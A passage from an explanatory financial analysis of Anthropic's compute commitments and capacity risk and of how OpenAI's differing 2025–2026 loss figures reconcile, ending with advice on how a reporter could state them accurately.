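A lab can also commit to buying too little compute. The table shows the example lab's profit at three levels of commitment. It assumes that the lab needs 60 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue and pays 50% extra for any compute it buys at short notice.

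| Committed compute | Profit if revenue is $80 | Profit if revenue is $100 | Profit if revenue is $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $7 | $9 | $11 |
| $60 | −$5 | $15 | $17 |
| $72 | −$17 | $3 | $23 |

The cautious lab never loses money, but when demand is high it earns less than half as much as the boldest one. Caution looks sensible in this example because the lab loses a full dollar for each dollar of capacity it doesn't use, but pays only a 50-cent premium for each dollar of capacity it is short.

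The example leaves out customers who give up because of usage limits. Short-term capacity may not be available at any price, and a lab that runs out has to limit usage. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum Group, cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic had this problem even after buying expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

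Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning that it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. Revenue has since grown so fast that Anthropic has been short of capacity, so its planning looks cautious so far. But this approach protects Anthropic only if its forecasts are good, and the contracts it signed in 2026 depend on demand in 2028 and later.

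### Warnings and price cuts

Anthropic has warned investors more than once that a profitable quarter may not be repeated. In May it cautioned them about the full year (Step 1), and in its S-1 it wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". It added that it must expand revenue rapidly to generate the cash for its commitments.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. In September it had $13.8 billion of signed contracts yet to fulfill (Step 6), about a fifth of what it must pay suppliers over the next twelve months. Many customers who pay by usage can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts.

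Lower prices are a separate risk. In the third quarter, lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts together reduced revenue by the $600 million mentioned in Step 2. Anthropic would have roughly broken even if customers had used the models just as much at the old prices. But lower prices encourage use, so the cuts probably cost Anthropic less than $600 million.

If a lab's compute is flexible, a price cut hurts more than a loss of customers, because the lab needs less compute when customers leave. If it cut prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, it would need as much compute as before, so even the flexible lab in the example would go from earning $15 to losing $5.

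### Can Anthropic pay?

Cape Fear Advisors project Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2027 at $81.7 billion if growth slows sharply and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. At the lower figure, the $70.7 billion of commitments would leave $11 billion, which wouldn't cover Anthropic's other costs. Those ran at about $18.5 billion a year in the third quarter, even excluding stock pay and donations. At the higher figure, Anthropic would have more than $100 billion left, though it would probably need to buy more compute than it has committed to.

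Anthropic could easily afford the slow year, because it had nearly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's level from October 2026 through 2030, it would take in about $288 billion, while its commitments and other cash costs would come to about $530 billion. Its savings would just about cover the $242 billion gap. This rough estimate leaves out interest income, which would help, and the $150 billion to $175 billion of contracts without fixed amounts, some of which would fall due by 2030. Anthropic could probably pay its bills for several years without growing, but it would report enormous losses and have little money left for the payments after 2030.

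In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) argues that better chips could more than make up for falling prices. It estimates that 7 gigawatts of capacity could bring Anthropic over $200 billion a year in revenue, even if the average price fell to $1 per million tokens. Recent contracts cost about $16 million a year per megawatt, so 7 gigawatts would cost about $112 billion. That is 56 cents per dollar of revenue, close to the 58 cents in the third quarter. Even in this favorable scenario, Anthropic's profit margin might not improve much unless compute also became cheaper.

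Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* is more cautious. Its analyst estimated Anthropic's margin at 44% before the filing and said it had to reach 70% to justify the expected share price. If the 70% margin counts all compute, Anthropic could spend only $60 billion on compute for every $200 billion of revenue. Its commitments average almost $120 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, so it would need close to $400 billion of revenue a year.

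In a harder test, the Financial Times calculated that Anthropic needs $602 billion of revenue to earn a 20% after-tax return on its commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). A 20% return on $900.9 billion is about $180 billion a year, so the $602 billion looks like annual revenue at a 30% profit margin. This test is probably too strict, because it treats the whole $900.9 billion as money that investors put in at the start. Most of it is closer to rent, which Anthropic will pay over 19 years, partly from the revenue that the capacity brings in.

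Anthropic's suppliers may also be unable to keep their side of the contracts. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reports growing fear and exasperation among lenders to the AI boom. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centers, but SpaceX, which he runs, is also an Anthropic supplier and would gain if the others failed.

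Anthropic's deals with two smaller cloud companies are the most at risk. Patience reports that Anthropic may end its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing its site, and that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found. If both deals fell through, Anthropic's commitments would fall by as much as $79.5 billion. It might then have to keep renting from SpaceX, which charges more and can end the contracts on 90 days' notice.

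## All the steps applied to OpenAI's accounts for 2025 and early 2026

Four figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss are in circulation: $60.4 billion, $38.5 billion, $20.9 billion and $8 billion. None of them is false, and the seven steps show which costs account for the difference between each figure and the next.

### Where OpenAI's figures come from

OpenAI has not published any accounts. It announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the likely date as the first half of that year. Under the 15-day rule in Step 1, the public may not see the accounts for months.

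The 2025 figures were leaked from OpenAI's audited annual accounts, and audited accounts are the best kind of source. Zitron shared the main lines with the Financial Times before publishing them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to the newspaper's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026), people familiar with the matter confirmed the figures, and OpenAI declined to comment.

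Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to reserve judgment on documents that only others had seen. That is a sensible default, but any reader can check that the four groups of costs add up to the total and that each loss in the accounts follows from the one before it, to within rounding. Zitron misread Anthropic's revenue (Step 1), but that was a mistake of interpretation, so it gives more reason to check his conclusions than his transcription.

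The figures for 2026 are weaker evidence because they are unaudited and cover only some lines of the accounts. They come from documents and calls for OpenAI's investors, which The Information, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg described.

### The operating loss

| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
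| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| General and administrative | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | −8.78 | −20.92 |
| Revaluation of investors' rights | Not given separately | −41.55 |
| Everything else below the operating line | −0.06 | +2.12 |
| **Total net loss** | −8.84 | −60.35 |
| Part assigned to other owners | +3.74 | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | −5.09 | −38.53 |

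*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that revenue beat OpenAI's internal target of $10 billion. It also puts spending at "nearly three dollars" for each dollar of revenue, which rounds up a lot from the $2.60 in the accounts.

About 9% of the revenue came from two of OpenAI's investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million). Those sales may be ordinary, but an investor has reasons to buy that other customers don't.

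The operating loss counts all compute, including training (Step 2). Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would be very profitable without the cost of training, but even if we remove the whole research budget, salaries included, it still had an operating loss of $1.7 billion for the year. Some of the remaining costs were stock pay, so an adjusted figure might have been slightly above zero, but that would not be "very profitable".

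The gross margin in these accounts is 43%, compared with the 33% that reporters had given. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI recorded part of the cost of free users as marketing, which would produce a gap like this. To explain the gap, about $1.3 billion would have to be recorded outside the cost of revenue. Sales and marketing expenses grew by $4.6 billion in a year, so they could include that amount.

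Steps 3 and 4 change little here. The $20.9 billion is a GAAP figure, so it already deducts stock pay and depreciation. Stock pay reached $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, according to *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* in Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. Neither Zitron nor the Financial Times gives a figure for depreciation, but half of OpenAI's total costs went to Microsoft, mostly for compute that OpenAI doesn't own, so EBITDA would probably not have looked much better.

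### The revaluation charge

Before October 2025, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into equity, instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI had to record these rights as a liability and increase that liability as the company's valuation rose, as Anthropic did with its notes (Step 5).

Zitron puts the resulting charge at $41.55 billion, for changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". (A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price.) But the Financial Times quotes a person familiar with the matter who put the charge at roughly $30 billion.

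The larger number, $41.55 billion, has to be the total. Adding $30 billion to the operating loss gives $50.9 billion, which leaves $9.4 billion of the net loss unexplained. Adding $41.55 billion gives $2.1 billion more than the net loss, and interest and similar income can plausibly account for much of that difference.

The $30 billion is probably either the charge on the convertible rights alone, with the warrants making up the rest, or the part of the charge that fell within the $38.5 billion, since the person was explaining why that figure had jumped. I don't see a way to tell which until OpenAI publishes its accounts, but the operating loss is the same either way.

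The Financial Times explains the cause of the charge more exactly than Zitron does. Under OpenAI's old structure, the rights counted as a liability, which grew as the company's value rose. Zitron attributes the charge to OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit to a for-profit company, but the conversion mattered because it was expected to stop the rights from being counted as a liability.

Its source therefore said that the charge was not expected to recur. But OpenAI recorded another $12.4 billion for revaluing investors' rights in the first quarter of 2026, after the conversion. The warrants may have survived the conversion, or the new charge may have come from that quarter's $122 billion funding round, if some investors had agreed a price but had not yet paid. Either way, readers should not assume that these charges have ended.

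### Losses that belong to other owners

Most headlines used the $38.5 billion figure, which is the hardest to interpret. If a parent company owns 60% of a subsidiary that loses $100 million, the group's accounts include the whole $100 million loss, then assign $40 million of it to the subsidiary's other owners, which accountants call noncontrolling interests. The remaining $60 million is the loss attributable to the parent.

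OpenAI also assigned $21.82 billion of its 2025 loss to other owners. Of that, $17.87 billion, by Zitron's figures, went to what the accounts call "noncontrolling members capital". The other $3.95 billion went to holders of "redeemable" interests, who can make the company buy them out in some circumstances. For most of the year, investors and staff held stakes in a for-profit business that OpenAI's non-profit controlled, so they shared its losses.

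The entry is standard and removes no costs, because the business lost $60.35 billion whoever bore the loss. Zitron describes it as OpenAI "removing" costs to lower its loss, and declines to speculate about its meaning. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, also leaves the meaning open. How OpenAI calculated the split is unknown.

The split also distorts comparisons between years. Other owners took 42% of the net loss in 2024 and 36% in 2025, so the loss attributed to OpenAI grew faster than the total loss.

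| | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 times |
| Operating loss | 2.4 times |
| Total net loss | 6.8 times |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 7.6 times |

The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's title is the last of these. TechSpot called the $39 billion figure "somewhat misleading", which is fair if you want to know how the business did. In the second row, OpenAI's operating loss fell from 237% of revenue to 160%.

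### The $8 billion

The smallest figure comes from the same person who spoke to the Financial Times. It is what remains after taking out the revaluation and other non-cash expenses, such as stock pay and computing credits from Microsoft. If the calculation starts from the total net loss, the steps are, in billions of dollars:

- Total net loss: −60.35
- Add back revaluation: +41.55
- Add back stock pay, Microsoft credits and other non-cash costs: about +10.8
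- Loss in cash terms: about −8

The $10.8 billion is the amount needed to reach $8 billion. If stock pay in the second half was at least as high as in the first, it made up $5 billion or more of that. This would leave at most about $5.8 billion for credits and everything else, including depreciation.

A lab can keep paying its staff in shares for as long as they accept them, but compute credits run out. By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had provided $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, according to heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*. Unless OpenAI had a reserve of unused credits, it soon had to pay cash for compute it had previously bought with credits, so the $8 billion is a poor guide to later years.

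This is the closest figure we have to OpenAI's cash burn for 2025, but it isn't free cash flow. It leaves out spending on equipment and doesn't reflect when bills are paid. At the end of the year OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of Microsoft's average charges. Those charges were already counted in the loss, but OpenAI hadn't yet paid them.

An earlier "net loss" forecast for OpenAI was probably also a cash figure that someone had mislabelled. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) described investor documents, first obtained by the Wall Street Journal, that forecast $13 billion of sales for the year, $22 billion of spending and a "net loss" of $9 billion. The sales forecast was almost exactly right. Audited costs were $12 billion higher than forecast, and the audited net loss was nearly seven times the forecast. OpenAI may have overspent, but $12 billion is also close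 to the non-cash costs above, which a cash forecast would have left out.

Comparing a company's cash with its operating loss can also make its position look worse than it is. Cape Fear Advisors divided OpenAI's year-end cash of about $25 billion by its operating loss and got roughly one year of runway. At a cash loss of $8 billion a year, the same money would have lasted about three years. Cape Fear also cites a projected cash burn of $25 billion to $27 billion for 2026, which is a better basis for saying that OpenAI needed new money within a year.

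### The first quarter of 2026

The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which summarizes a report by The Information, gives an operating loss of $9.3 billion, a net loss of over $21.3 billion and cash burn of about $3.7 billion. The Decoder's earlier article *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* gives an adjusted operating margin of minus 122%.

These look like four unrelated losses, but they reconcile well. In billions of dollars:

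- Adjusted operating loss (122% of 5.7): −6.95
- Deduct stock pay: about −2.35
- **Operating loss:** −9.3
- Deduct revaluation: −12.4
- Add other income, net: about +0.4
- **Net loss:** −21.3

OpenAI reported "more than" $2.3 billion of stock pay, which matches the second line. So stock pay accounts for essentially the whole difference between the adjusted and GAAP operating losses, and the adjusted figure can't exclude training or any other large cost. The other income is a reasonable size for a company earning interest on tens of billions of dollars.

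The lines leading to the net loss here show no split between owners, so it is the total, before any part goes to other owners. It is comparable to the $60.35 billion for 2025, not the $38.5 billion, which is a different measure.

Cash burn was a little over half the adjusted loss. The remaining gap of about $3.3 billion must come from interest, other non-cash costs and the timing of payments (Step 6), less whatever OpenAI spent on equipment. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

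The title about $1.22 is wrong because the adjusted operating loss doesn't measure how much cash a lab burns. OpenAI burned about 65 cents for each dollar of revenue in the quarter.

### The second and third quarters

| $ billions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |
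| Stock pay and any other excluded costs | −2.3 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| **Operating loss** | −9.3 | −12.3 | about −13.5 |
| Operating margin | −163% | −184% | −135% |

The second-quarter operating loss comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). The adjusted losses and margins for the last two quarters come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

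No outlet gave a GAAP operating loss for the third quarter, so it has to be calculated. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. Adding that to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives a GAAP operating loss of $13.5 billion. The actual loss could be larger if OpenAI has begun excluding something else, but in the first two quarters stock pay was enough to explain the gap between the adjusted and GAAP losses.

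A reader who skips this step can mistake a growing loss for a shrinking one. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports third-quarter "operating losses" of $10.9 billion without the word "adjusted". On a consistent basis, the loss grew by about $1.2 billion, but comparing the $10.9 billion with the $12.3 billion operating loss reported in August makes it look as if the loss shrank by $1.4 billion.

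Whether OpenAI is getting closer to a profit depends on which measure we use. Its margins improved sharply in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $3.3 billion. But total costs, including stock pay, rose from $19.0 billion to about $23.5 billion, or about $1.36 for each extra dollar of revenue. A company whose costs keep rising by more than its revenue can improve its margin for a long time, but it will never break even.

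Dina also reports that OpenAI told investors it ended September with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. That is about 25% more than four times its actual revenue for the three months, because sales were still rising. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI records some partner sales net and Anthropic records them gross (Step 2).

In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $22.4 billion and an operating loss of about $35 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion.

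### What OpenAI has promised to spend

The leaked figures help least with step 7, because Zitron's article doesn't cover the notes that would list OpenAI's commitments. One large contract is public, though. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of its restructuring, according to CIO Dive. That is more than six years of OpenAI's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

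Sacra cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI expected its free cash flow to total negative $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. At the end of March it had more than $73 billion in cash and securities. Judging by how much its balance had risen since December, at most about $52 billion of the $122 billion round had arrived in cash by then, so more was still to come. But even the full round would cover less than half of the projected total.

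Investors may also have become more cautious. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investor interest fell short of expectations.

### How outsiders estimated the losses before the leak

Until June 2026, the best official evidence of OpenAI's losses was in Microsoft's quarterly reports. Microsoft used the equity method, under which an investor with a large stake records its share of the other company's profit or loss as its own.

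Microsoft reported that OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter from July to September 2025. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that the whole reduction came from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so dividing $3.1 billion by 0.27 gives a quarterly loss of about $11.5 billion for OpenAI. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* gives the same figure, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* puts it slightly higher.

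Both inputs to this division are doubtful. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's loss after tax. The loss before tax was $4.1 billion, and dividing that by 27% gives $15.2 billion. The 27% is Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at the end of October, a month after the quarter ended. Microsoft has said that it held 32.5% before counting OpenAI's latest funding rounds. With that stake, the estimates become $9.5 billion after tax and $12.6 billion before it. The full range is therefore $9.5 billion to $15.2 billion. The pre-tax figures are the better match for a company that pays little tax.

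Some readers then used the result to estimate the cost of running OpenAI. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron added a $12 billion loss to about $3.3 billion of revenue and suggested that operations had cost over $15 billion in three months. But the equity method uses net losses, which include revaluation as well as operating costs. OpenAI's costs for all of 2025 turned out to be $34 billion, so $15 billion in one quarter is very unlikely.

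The method then broke down completely:

| Quarter | Effect on Microsoft's net income | OpenAI's result, if divided by 27% | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | −$3.1 billion | −$11.5 billion | None for the quarter alone |
| October to December 2025 | +$7.6 billion | +$28.1 billion | A net loss, probably above $30 billion |
| January to March 2026 | −$14 million | −$52 million | A net loss of $21.3 billion |

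OpenAI had a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that and the third-quarter range from the full-year figure of $60.35 billion gives an estimated fourth-quarter loss of $32 billion to $37 billion. Yet Microsoft recorded a gain, most likely because the restructuring increased the book value of its stake.

In the following quarter, 27% of OpenAI's loss would have been about $5.8 billion, but Microsoft recorded almost nothing. An investor that uses the equity method normally records a gain when others buy new shares at a higher price than the value in its own books. OpenAI was raising money at a pre-investment valuation of $730 billion that quarter, so such a gain probably cancelled out Microsoft's share of the loss.

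### A sentence for a careful reporter

A reporter with all this material might write:

OpenAI has not published its accounts. According to calculations from leaked investor figures, it had an operating loss of about $35 billion on revenue of $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in all of 2025.

The sentence gives the source, the periods and the measure. It uses the GAAP operating loss, which includes training and stock pay but not the revaluation. A second sentence could add that the cash loss in 2025 was much smaller, at about $8 billion.

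The same 2025 accounts also support these two headlines:

- **"OpenAI makes $5.6 billion gross profit as sales more than triple."** Revenue minus the cost of revenue is $5.57 billion, and sales did rise 3.5 times. But the headline leaves out $26.5 billion of research, marketing and administrative costs.
- **"OpenAI loses $60 billion in a year, nearly seven times as much as in 2024."** Both numbers are correct, but more than two thirds of the loss is a revaluation that used no cash, and the operating loss rose 2.4 times while revenue rose 3.5 times.
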